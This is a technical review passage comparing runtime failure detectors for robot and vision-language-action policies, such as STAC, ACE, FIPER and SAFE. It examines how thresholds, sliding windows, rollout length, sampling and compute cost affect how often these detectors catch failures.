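An AND rule that combines ACE with a novelty score misses every failure that ACE misses, however strange the scene looks. In Cover Object, the object's unfamiliar position might well have produced a high novelty score. But if an action score catches only 12% of such failures, as STAC did, an AND rule that includes it can catch at most 12% of them. If half of a robot's failures are of this kind, the rule can catch at most 56% overall, even if it detects every other failure.

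Lowering ACE's threshold would avoid this, but ACE would then raise alarms even during ordinary plans that agree. The monitor would depend mainly on novelty and flag unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle, which the AND rule is meant to prevent. Römer and colleagues take the 91% detection rate as evidence that failures usually involve both unfamiliar observations and scattered plans. That may be true of their five tasks, but none was chosen to produce confident failures, so the figure should not be applied to a task like Cover Object.

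*VLA-FAIL* combines the same two kinds of evidence, raising an alarm when either its novelty score or ACC does. The novelty score measures how far the policy's internal features are from their average in the training data, relative to their normal variation. The monitor always starts from the same noise so that random sampling doesn't affect the features. With the novelty score, the monitor can detect a failure in an unfamiliar scene even when the plans agree.

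Whether combining ACC with the novelty score helps depends on the task. When a robot had to put cubes in a drawer, the combination raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.83 to 0.91 for X-VLA and from 0.62 to 0.68 for π0.5. In the toy kitchen, it lowered the area for π0.5 from 0.99 to 0.74, because the novelty score did poorly there. On average across the six real tasks, ACC alone was about as good as the combination for X-VLA (0.95 versus 0.94) and better for π0.5 (0.83 versus 0.77).

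A novelty score can only help detect a failure if the scene is unfamiliar. A robot that picks up the blue block when asked for the red one may be looking at a table just like those in its training data. To catch that failure, a monitor has to compare the robot's actions with its instructions.

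## When a high score does not mean failure

Plans can also conflict in a rollout that succeeds. If the calibration rollouts contain no such conflicts, the monitor raises false alarms. If they contain many, the threshold rises and the monitor misses failures.

### Choosing between modes

The FIPER paper (Römer et al.) criticizes STAC for giving high scores when a policy properly chooses between modes. When a robot approaches an obstacle, its plans may go both left and right at one inference and only left at the next, because the new camera image shows the robot slightly to the left. The two batches then differ a lot, although the robot has only made a decision that the task requires.

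How much does a decision add to the score? Suppose a policy divides its plans evenly among $n$ modes that are tight and far apart relative to the bandwidth. With large batches, narrowing the choice to $m$ of these modes gives an MMD distance of

$$\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$$

Going directly from six modes to one scores 0.83. Going from six to two scores 0.33, and then going from two to one scores 0.50, for the same total. Narrowing to one mode therefore adds less than 1 to a running total, however many steps it takes, while each complete reversal adds 2.

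STAC can account for the disagreement that decisions cause because it sets its threshold from the total scores of successful rollouts, which also contain decisions. If every success contains about two decisions, the threshold already allows for them, and a reversal still produces a noticeably higher total.

The defence fails when the number of decisions varies. Suppose successful rollouts contain one to six left-or-right decisions, each adding 0.5. Ignoring sampling noise, their totals range from 0.5 to 3, so the threshold is about 3. A failing rollout with one decision and one complete reversal totals only 2.5, so the monitor misses it. A successful rollout with eight decisions, perhaps because the robot needs several attempts at a grasp, totals 4 and raises a false alarm. The defence is also weaker if the monitor uses only the latest inference, because the score from a single decision must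 then stay below the threshold by itself.

STAC's results in the FIPER tests, with a window of 15 inferences and a constant threshold, look more like missed failures than false alarms:

| Task | Calibration rollouts | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 50 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Stacking | 50 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Push-T | 50 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Pretzel | 10 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
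| Push Chair | 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Römer and colleagues describe Sorting, Stacking and Push-T as strongly multimodal and attribute the low detection rates to this. That is plausible, since decisions in the calibration rollouts would raise the threshold, but the tabulated results can't separate this cause from others. In Sorting, for example, a rollout ends as soon as a block falls off the table, which leaves the score little time to rise.

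### Slow successes and quiet failures

A running total grows at every inference, so it partly measures time. Suppose successful rollouts last 20 inferences and score about 1 point at each, and the alarm threshold is 22. A slow rollout with the same score per inference raises an alarm at inference 23 because it lasts longer. A stalled rollout that scores 0.3 at each of 60 inferences reaches only 18 and raises no alarm. Low scores during a stall are realistic. *FailureSpot* (2026), which trains a detector to find the moment of failure, notes that stuck or idle robots often output small actions that vary little over time.

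The next table adds two monitors to this example. One sums the scores from the last five inferences and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 7 points. The other is a clock that raises an alarm after 22 inferences, whatever the robot does.

| Rollout | Running total | Window of five | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal success: 20 inferences at 1 point | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Slow success: 30 inferences at 1 point | Inference 23 | No alarm | Inference 23 |
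| Stall: 60 inferences at 0.3 points | No alarm | No alarm | Inference 23 |
| Conflict: 1 point for 7 inferences, then 2 points | Inference 15 | Inference 10 | Inference 23 |

The windowed score doesn't rise just because the robot is slow, and it detects the conflict five inferences earlier than the running total does. Neither detects the stall, because both require a high score per inference.

### Running totals, windows and single inferences

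Römer and colleagues compared a running total with a sliding window, using the same kind of constant threshold for both. The running total could be more accurate, but it raised alarms much later. It did far better in tasks where failed rollouts last much longer than successful ones, so they concluded that it detects failures mainly by their length. They prefer a window because it can warn before the failure is complete, even if it causes more false alarms. Accepting more false alarms for earlier warnings may make sense in surgical assistance, but a longer window may suit a warehouse, where a misplaced object is seldom dangerous.

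The difference in length can be large. In Push-T, failed rollouts run to the time limit of 38 inferences, while the average over all rollouts is 31. About 35% of the test rollouts succeed, so if the average covers those rollouts, a successful one lasts only about 18 inferences. The score for a failed rollout is then a sum of roughly twice as many distances as the score for a successful one.

This probably explains part of a discrepancy between two tests on Push-T. Agia and colleagues detected 95% of failures with a running total, while Römer and colleagues detected 49% with a window of 15, at a similar true negative rate. Römer and colleagues also averaged their results over ten thresholds instead of using one, so the window may not be the only reason. Length can't easily explain why STAC outperformed the other scores in the original test, though, because Agia and colleagues summed those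 scores in the same way.

Using no window is worse. When Römer and colleagues based each decision on the latest inference alone, with a threshold that varied over the rollout, the monitors flagged most successful rollouts and gave only slightly earlier warnings. Without a window, a single high score is enough to raise an alarm, and a longer rollout has more chances to produce one. If every inference in a successful rollout independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, false alarms occur in 18% of successes with 20 inferences and 45% of those with 60. A window reduces the effect of isolated peaks, but rollout length still matters.

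The best window also depends on the score and the threshold. Measured by timestep-wise accuracy, FIPER's novelty score did best with a window of one inference and a constant threshold, while ACE did best with a window of 45 and a threshold that varied over time. Unlike a threshold set separately for each timestep, a constant threshold based on the highest score in each successful rollout already allows for isolated peaks.

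Another problem with varying the threshold over time is that it assumes successful rollouts follow similar schedules. If a robot needs a second attempt to grasp an object, everything afterwards happens later than in the calibration rollouts, and the monitor compares scores from different stages of the task. There are also few or no calibration scores for times by which nearly all successful rollouts have finished. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because its drawer task varies a lot in length.

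Other monitors test for persistence in different ways. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) averages model disagreement over a sliding window. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a detector that reads the policy's internal features instead of its plans. The detector raises an alarm only after the score has exceeded its threshold for several consecutive frames, so a one-frame peak can't cause an alarm, however high it is. If this rule were applied to plan disagreement, though, it could miss a robot whose plans conflict at every other inference, while an average would catch the problem.

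### Comparing a monitor with a clock

In many tests, a successful rollout ends when the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit. A detector that uses only elapsed time can then appear very accurate. If it is set to raise an alarm at the time by which 95% of successes have finished, and that time comes before the limit, it catches every failure and flags only 5% of successes, yet it is nearly useless for early warning. High accuracy over whole rollouts therefore doesn't show that a monitor detects anything except slowness, and researchers should report the accuracy of an elapsed-time detector for comparison.

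*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* does this for OpenVLA-OFT, a generalist policy that predicts eight actions at once and always gives the same plan for the same input. On one group of LIBERO tasks, successes took a median of 13 inferences and failures 28. The number of inferences alone had a ROC-AUC of 1.000. The paper then scored four kinds of disagreement over whole rollouts and over the first five inferences, which every rollout reached:

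| Source of disagreement | ROC-AUC, whole rollout | ROC-AUC, first five inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |
| Noise in the network's activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |

Every 95% confidence interval in the last column includes 0.5. But with only 14 failures in 500 rollouts, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A version with an extra mug on the table produced 51 failures, and in that version temporal consistency over the first five inferences had a ROC-AUC of 0.524, with an interval of 0.430 to 0.622. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of failures would also have flagged 84% of successes.

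These results are more useful as a caution about evaluation than as evidence about overlap scores. The robot executed all eight actions before each new inference, so successive chunks had no overlap. The paper instead uses the distance between the last executed action and the first new one. It did not test STAC, because the policy always produces the same plan for a given input.

Five inferences may also be too few for a failure to have begun. The paper's remedy is to compare, at each inference $t$, only the rollouts that are still running. If $S_t$ is a rollout's score so far, the measure is

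$$\mathrm{AUC}_t = P\left(S_t^{\text{failure}} > S_t^{\text{success}} \mid \text{both are running at } t\right)$$

All the rollouts in such a comparison have lasted equally long. In the mug tests, temporal consistency was no better than chance for the first seven inferences but was one of the best scores by the twelfth, so it reflects more than rollout length. By then, however, a typical success is almost over, and the successes still running are unusually slow. These may contain more corrections than normal, which would make them harder to tell from failures.

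ActProbe's inputs include elapsed time. Huang and colleagues control for rollout length only partly, by reporting ActProbe's results on the first quarter of each rollout. In a supplementary test on three benchmarks, its ROC-AUC was between 73% and 80% over the first quarter and between 88% and 99% over whole rollouts. Some of that increase should come from failures becoming more obvious as they develop, but we can't tell how much without a time-only baseline.

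Detection times also help check whether a detector is only tracking elapsed time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tests several detectors trained only on successes and reports that the best average detection time came before successful rollouts finished. A detector that used only elapsed time couldn't flag failures that early without also flagging many successes.

There is similar evidence for STAC. Agia and colleagues plotted its running total against time and found that it rose faster in failures than in successes. In their Close Box tests with familiar boxes, summed novelty scores from two general-purpose image encoders caught every failure and raised no alarm in 95% of successes, but took 15.7 and 17.9 seconds on average to detect the failures. Those totals may mostly have measured elapsed time, as they would if the scores were nearly constant at each inference.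 STAC was about as accurate in less than half the time, so it must have detected something besides elapsed time. With rescaled boxes its alarms came later, and episode length may have influenced them more.

### Fast or random surroundings

Even a perfect policy has to change its plans when something unpredictable happens. The linear toy case by Chi and colleagues shows how much. Suppose the state is a single number and a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$ hits it at every timestep. The expected squared disagreement on the first overlapping action is then

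$$G^2\sigma^2\,\frac{1-M^{2k}}{1-M^2}$$

where $G$ is the strength of the demonstrator's corrections and $M$ is the share of a deviation that remains after one timestep. With $M = 0.9$, the fraction is 1.8 for an execution horizon of 2, 3.0 for 4 and 4.3 for 8.

This supports Agia and colleagues' advice to shorten the execution horizon in fast-moving or random surroundings, since each comparison then covers fewer disturbances. But a shorter horizon also makes comparisons more frequent. Over eight timesteps, four comparisons with $k = 2$ add up to 7.2, while a single comparison with $k = 8$ gives 4.3. Shortening the horizon therefore helps a monitor that uses the latest inference or a fixed number of inferences, but in this example it makes a running total noisier.

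The advice has little experimental support so far. Agia and colleagues varied $k$ only in Push-T, where nothing moves unless the robot pushes it, and detection dropped sharply at the shortest horizon. Calibrating in equally unpredictable surroundings would raise the threshold, which would prevent many false alarms but also cause the detector to miss small conflicts.

### Noisy and binary actions

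A small difference in gripper timing can raise a disagreement score more than a difference in position that lasts many timesteps. Suppose a policy's positions run from −1 to +1 over a 50 cm workspace, and its gripper command is −1 for open and +1 for closed. If two plans differ by 1 cm along one axis for 12 timesteps, their squared distance is $12 \times 0.04^2 = 0.019$. If they differ only in that one closes the gripper a timestep later, the squared distance is 4, about 200 times as much, even though the later grasp may be just as good.

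STAC, ACE and ACC all leave out gripper commands, and Agia and colleagues recommend dropping other noisy components too. Little evidence supports these exclusions. Adding orientation did not improve ACE, but Agia and colleagues report no comparison of STAC with and without gripper commands. In *SAFE*'s test with π0, gripper commands were the most useful part of the action. A monitor could score the gripper separately, with its own threshold, so that it still counts without dominating the distance.

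The last actions of a chunk can also be noisy because they are furthest in the future. The comparison can leave them out, but STAC was no more accurate in Close Box and Push Chair with 12 actions than with 16.

### Calibrating on the wrong rollouts

Setting the threshold on the existing demonstrations caused many false alarms when Agia and colleagues tried it with STAC. The threshold ends up too low, probably because the policy's plans are unusually consistent on the data it learned from. When the policy controls the robot itself, small errors lead to states that the demonstrations don't contain, where it makes further errors.

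The remedy is to use the policy's own successful rollouts, but someone still has to decide which are acceptable. If a robot closes a box but damages the lids, including that rollout makes the monitor treat such behaviour as normal. Excluding it lowers the threshold, and the monitor may then flag similar rollouts that officially count as successes. Those alarms are false only if the owner doesn't care about damage to the lids.

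Rollouts from one set of tasks are a poor basis for setting a threshold on another. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, the typical action disagreement across reworded instructions was about twice as high on one group of LIBERO tasks as on another. A threshold meant to flag 10% of inferences flagged 39% when it was set on one group and applied to the other.

A threshold can also become wrong when the robot responds to the score. The same paper tested a controller that replans more often when disagreement is high. The threshold was calibrated on the right group of tasks with a target of 10%, but 15.6% of inferences exceeded it under a fixed schedule and 33.3% under the adaptive one. The adaptive controller makes more of its inferences in situations that score highly. The paper proposes recalibrating repeatedly on the adaptive controller's rollouts, or weighting the calibration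 data to match them, but tests neither.

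## How the scores fare in later tests and on generalist policies

STAC's reported balanced accuracy on Push-T is lower in each of three successive papers. Agia and colleagues reported more than 0.90 in 2024. Römer and colleagues measured 0.71 in the FIPER paper and 0.55, which is close to chance, in the 2026 paper on velocity-field disagreement (VFD). All three tests used $H = 16$ and $k = 8$ but differed in many other ways.

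| | 2024 test | FIPER test | VFD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Above 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| True positive rate | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| True negative rate | Above 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Rollouts | New | From the 2024 test | New |
| Policy | Diffusion, 200 demonstrations | Same as 2024 | Flow matching, 50 demonstrations |
| Samples per inference | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Distances that count towards an alarm | All so far | Last 15 | Latest only |
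| Calibration rollouts | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Thresholds | One | Average over ten | One |

False alarms stayed rare throughout, so the whole decline is in the share of failures that STAC detected.

The first drop can't be due to the policy, because the FIPER test reused the 2024 recordings. It also can't be due only to averaging over ten thresholds. If STAC detected 95% of failures at a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, it would detect at least 95% at each of the six thresholds for rates from 5% to 10%, because tolerating more false alarms can't lower detection. Even if it detected nothing at the other four thresholds, the average would be at least 57%, but the measured average was 49%.

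That leaves the window as the most likely cause. Römer and colleagues chose STAC's window and type of threshold to maximise timestep-wise accuracy across all five tasks. This measure penalises late alarms, so STAC might have detected more failures with settings chosen for balanced accuracy.

The second drop is harder to explain because nearly everything changed at once. The new policy succeeded in only a fifth of its rollouts, and the test included no unfamiliar situations. The monitor also used only the latest distance, so if successful rollouts contain choices between modes, the score may never reach the threshold in a failure with many smaller conflicts. Running all three versions of the score on the same rollouts would separate the effect of using only the latest distance from the effect of the policy.

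### STAC on the other FIPER tasks

STAC averaged 0.68 over the five FIPER tasks. Its best result was 0.88 on Push Chair, the other task with recordings from the 2024 paper. This is close to the original balanced accuracy of 0.85, when Agia and colleagues detected 8 of 10 failures with one false alarm in 10 successes. A window of 15 inferences covers most of each Push Chair rollout, which lasts at most 22 inferences, but less than half of a Push-T failure, which lasts 38. This fits the idea that the window caused the drop in Push-T, although 20 test rollouts are too few to be sure.

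Block sorting gave the worst result, 0.48. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid plans, but the number of samples may also matter. The sorting test used 32 samples per inference, while Agia and colleagues needed 256 for their most varied tasks. For a policy that stays evenly split between two modes, sampling noise with 32 samples adds about 0.46 to the disagreement score over a 15-inference window, nearly as much as a real decision adds. With 256 samples, it adds 0.06. Repeating the sorting test with more samples would show how much sampling noise contributed to the poor result.

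### STAC and ACE on generalist policies

In the VFD paper, Römer and colleagues also tested both scores on the generalist policy SmolVLA. As in their Push-T test, an alarm depended only on the latest score.

| Test | STAC: TPR / TNR | STAC: balanced accuracy | ACE: TPR / TNR | ACE: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, small policy | 0.13 / 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.23 / 0.86 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO-Plus, SmolVLA | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 |
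| Three real tasks, SmolVLA | 0.04 / 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.85 | 0.54 |

STAC and ACE detect failures about as well on LIBERO-Plus as on the FIPER tasks, so using a generalist policy does not by itself make either score ineffective. Across six kinds of disturbance, STAC's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 and ACE's between 0.73 and 0.76, while the policy's success rate ranged from 34% to 64%. When the camera had moved, ACE did slightly better than VFD (0.73 against 0.72).

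On the real robot, STAC flagged 17% of successes but only 4% of failures, and it was below chance in all three tasks. *VLA-FAIL* had also reported that STAC was worse than chance with X-VLA in five of six real tasks, though it did much better with π0.5 on the same robot. The scores can therefore be useful on real robots, but anyone who uses STAC on one should first check it on recorded failures.

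Several differences between the simulated and real tests could have affected the results. The simulated policy outputs changes in position, while the real one outputs target positions. The real tests added distracting objects to the background, which may have caused more confident failures, and the thresholds came from only 10 successes per task. The width of the grid cells could also have hurt ACE's results. Römer and colleagues used one relative width for every policy, whereas two policies in *VLA-FAIL* needed widths that differed by a factor of 50.

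ACE only weakly predicted which tasks are hard for a generalist policy. In the ranking test that Römer and colleagues also used for VFD, where a perfect score is 1, ACE scored 0.31 for SmolVLA, 0.14 for X-VLA and −0.29 for FastWAM. The negative score means that FastWAM tended to do slightly better on tasks where its plans were more scattered.

#### A re-test on four policies

The picture is more favourable to STAC in a July 2026 comparison by Rao and colleagues, who gave both scores 32 samples per inference. They replaced the original thresholds with CUSUM, a method from quality control. If $z_t$ is the latest score, the monitor computes

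$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-k} + z_t - \mu_0 - 0.25\,\sigma\right)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma$ are the typical level and spread of the scores in 50 successful rollouts. Normal scores pull $S_t$ back towards zero, and only persistently high ones build up. A slow success therefore doesn't raise an alarm merely by lasting longer, as it can with a plain running total. The table gives the share of failures detected with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

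| Policy | LIBERO: STAC | LIBERO: ACE | RoboCasa: STAC | RoboCasa: ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% | 85% | 6% | 30% |
| SmolVLA | 77% | 64% | 56% | 25% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 62% | 68% | 54% | 62% |
| VLA-JEPA | 85% | 66% | 49% | 42% |

STAC detected 79% of failures on average in LIBERO, much better than one would expect from the VFD paper. The way the monitor accumulates scores probably explains part of the difference, but the policies and disturbances differed too.

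Failed rollouts run to the time limit here, so some of these detections could still reflect elapsed time. For π0.5 on LIBERO, STAC's median alarm came 22 inferences before the end of a failure. Failures last 28, 30 or 52 inferences depending on the task group, and successes last 15.5 on average. A lead of 22 puts the alarm around inference 8 in a 30-inference failure, well before a typical success finishes, but around inference 30 in a 52-inference failure, when a rule based only on elapsed time would also have raised an alarm.

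STAC detected only 6% of π0.5's failures on RoboCasa, partly because the policy executes each chunk in full before it plans again, which leaves STAC no overlap to compare. ACE needs no overlap, yet it detected only 30% of the same failures, so missing overlap isn't the only difficulty. Almost every detector did worse on RoboCasa, and Rao and colleagues suspect that its failures are more varied and harder to detect. They also found a few rollouts in which the robot completed the task but the simulator recorded a failure. A detector that correctly raises no alarm in such a rollout is counted as missing a failure.

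#### STAC with single samples

Huang and colleagues tested the single-chunk form of STAC because it had done better than the repeated-sample form when *SAFE* reproduced the method. Across seven tests, its ROC-AUC over the first quarter of each rollout was between 62% and 78%. The score needs no training, and it was well above chance for π0, π0.5 and GR00T.

ACE was weaker than single-chunk STAC in the one setting with reported results for both. For π0.5 on RoboCasa's single-stage tasks, scoring resampled chunks with ACE's entropy and no learned component reached 59% on one set of tasks and 61% on another, compared with 62% and 66% for single-chunk STAC.

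### The case for looking elsewhere

Most competing detectors use the policy's inputs instead of its planned actions. Römer and colleagues give this approach some support in the FIPER paper, where they concluded that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs.

A policy computes its distribution of plans from an internal encoding of the observation and instruction, so any information about the situation in sampled plans is already in that encoding. An ideal detector that reads the encoding could therefore never do worse than one that reads only the samples. Real detectors lack this guarantee because they have to learn from a limited number of rollouts which parts of a large encoding matter. An action score discards most of the encoding, which loses information but reduces the risk of overfitting.

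*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* introduced logpZO, the best-known detector of unusual observations in these comparisons. It trains a flow-matching model to turn noise into encodings like those in normal operation. To score a new encoding $e$, the version in the VFD paper takes one large step backwards along the learned velocity field $v$:

$$z = e - v(e, 1), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert z\rVert^2$$

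Familiar encodings map back to ordinary noise, and unfamiliar ones map to an unusually long $z$. Training does not require failures. *SAFE*, the hidden-state detector that learns from labelled failures, can in principle recognise a confident failure that does not increase the disagreement between plans.

The next table compares STAC and ACE with two detectors of unusual observations, logpZO and FIPER's random network distillation (RND). The last two rows aren't comparable with the rows above because they average detection rates from the July 2026 re-test over its four policies.

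| Test | Measure | STAC | ACE | logpZO | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five FIPER tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Push-T, VFD test | Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Three real tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| LIBERO | TPR | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| RoboCasa | TPR | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

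The strongest evidence for observation-based detection comes from the real tasks, where both observation-based detectors did far better than either action score and raised their alarms early. On the other tasks, ACE matched or beat them. In the FIPER tests, the larger gap between the average scores of successes and failures didn't lead to better detection. Another observation-based method, which clusters encodings with k-means, separated the averages fairly well but still flagged 76% of successes. Many successes can score above the threshold even when the averages are well separated.

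### Novelty is not failure

The usual reply is that such detectors measure whether a scene is new, and a policy can succeed in a new scene or fail in a familiar one. The results fit this well. On LIBERO-Plus, where every test scene contains a disturbance, both observation-based detectors caught 99% of failures but raised no alarm in only about 36% of successes. In the VFD paper's Push-T test nothing was unfamiliar, the policy still failed in 80% of rollouts, and both detectors were near chance. (STAC and ACE were barely better, so this is no victory for disagreement.)

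The same problem may explain the low detection rates on LIBERO, where π0.5 succeeded in 96% of rollouts and the scenes were presumably much like its training data. But Rao and colleagues trained each observation-based detector on only 32 successful rollouts. That may be a realistic number for someone deploying a robot to collect, but it is few examples for learning what normal camera images look like, so these detectors might improve with more data.

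The objection to hidden-state detectors is instead that they overfit to their training tasks. The results of Huang and colleagues allow a fairly clean check of this because they include single-chunk STAC, which learns nothing from the training tasks. Its scores therefore show whether the unseen tasks were simply harder. The table averages early ROC-AUC over the three policy-benchmark combinations in which they tested every method on both sets of tasks.

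| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-chunk STAC | 67% | 68% |
| SAFE, per-inference network | 75% | 64% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 75% | 65% |
| Nearest neighbours among hidden states | 64% | 57% |

STAC did about equally well on seen and unseen tasks, so the unseen tasks were probably no harder, and SAFE's drop of 10 or 11 points looks like overfitting. But with π0.5 on RoboCasa, the recurrent version of SAFE fell only from 75% to 73% and stayed well ahead of STAC's 66%. The drops for π0 and GR00T were large, though the averages don't show this, and nothing in the results explains why π0.5 was different.

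When the tasks are not new, hidden states may well be a better signal of failure than action disagreement. SAFE, which uses hidden states, had the highest average detection rate in the comparison by Rao and colleagues, although it was trained on only 16 successes and 16 failures. It detected 83% of π0.5's failures on RoboCasa, almost all of which STAC missed. But it detected only 23% of GR00T's failures on the same benchmark, and its detection rate typically varied by 5 to 10 percentage points between repeated runs, compared with 1 to 4 for STAC.

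Adding an observation-based detector to an action score doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. In that comparison, FIPER's full monitor detected 55% of failures on average, the same as ACE alone. This is consistent with its AND rule, which raises an alarm only when both detectors do and so can't catch a failure that either one misses.

If failures have been recorded on the tasks the robot will perform, a hidden-state classifier is probably the first method to try. If there are no such recordings, or the tasks keep changing, the evidence favours an action score, provided a trial on the actual robot confirms that it works.

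### What repeated sampling costs

STAC and ACE have usually used 32 to 256 samples per inference. This takes little compute for small policies, but Römer and colleagues warn in the FIPER paper that this could change for robots with many joints, such as humanoids.

How much time the score adds for a generalist policy depends on how much of the network has to run again for each sample. In SmolVLA, about 460 million parameters process the images and instruction, and only 97 million generate the actions. A monitor can run the first part once and reuse its output for every sample. Römer and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds for that part and, with a batch of eight chunks, 14 milliseconds for each of the ten flow-matching steps. The total for eight chunks is 165 milliseconds, no longer than the 170 milliseconds they measured for one. Sampling a small batch therefore adds almost no time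 on a fast graphics card such as the RTX 5090 they used.

Larger batches eventually use all of the processor's capacity. If the time for each step grew in proportion to the batch size beyond eight, which is a pessimistic assumption, 32 samples would take about 0.6 seconds and 256 would take 4.5 seconds. The robot in these experiments executed each chunk for one second, so 32 samples would fit within that time but 256 would not.

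Measurements on other policies, by Ben-Ami and colleagues and in *VLA-FAIL*, suggest that the cost can be high in practice.

| Policy or test | Time for one chunk | With repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 550 million parameters | 170 ms | About 165 ms for 8 chunks, estimated from its parts |
| Tests by Ben-Ami and colleagues | 68 ms | 583 ms for 20 chunks |
| X-VLA, 900 million parameters | 136 ms | Too slow for real time with 32 chunks |
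| π0.5, 3.6 billion parameters | 77 ms | Too slow for real time with 32 chunks |

These figures come from different hardware and software, so they don't show how computation time grows with the number of parameters. An implementation that reprocesses the images for every sample would also be much slower than one that reuses the result.

The robot needs only one action chunk to keep moving. A monitor could draw the other samples, preferably on a second processor, while the robot carries out the first actions. Sampling would then delay the alarm but not the robot. A delayed alarm may be acceptable when the robot is folding a cloth, but less so when it is about to hit something.

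Signals that need less computation can detect as many failures as STAC. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, denoising acceleration detected 66% of failures on average without drawing extra samples, while STAC detected 60% with 32 samples per inference. Without π0.5 on RoboCasa, where STAC had no overlapping actions to compare, both detected about 68%.
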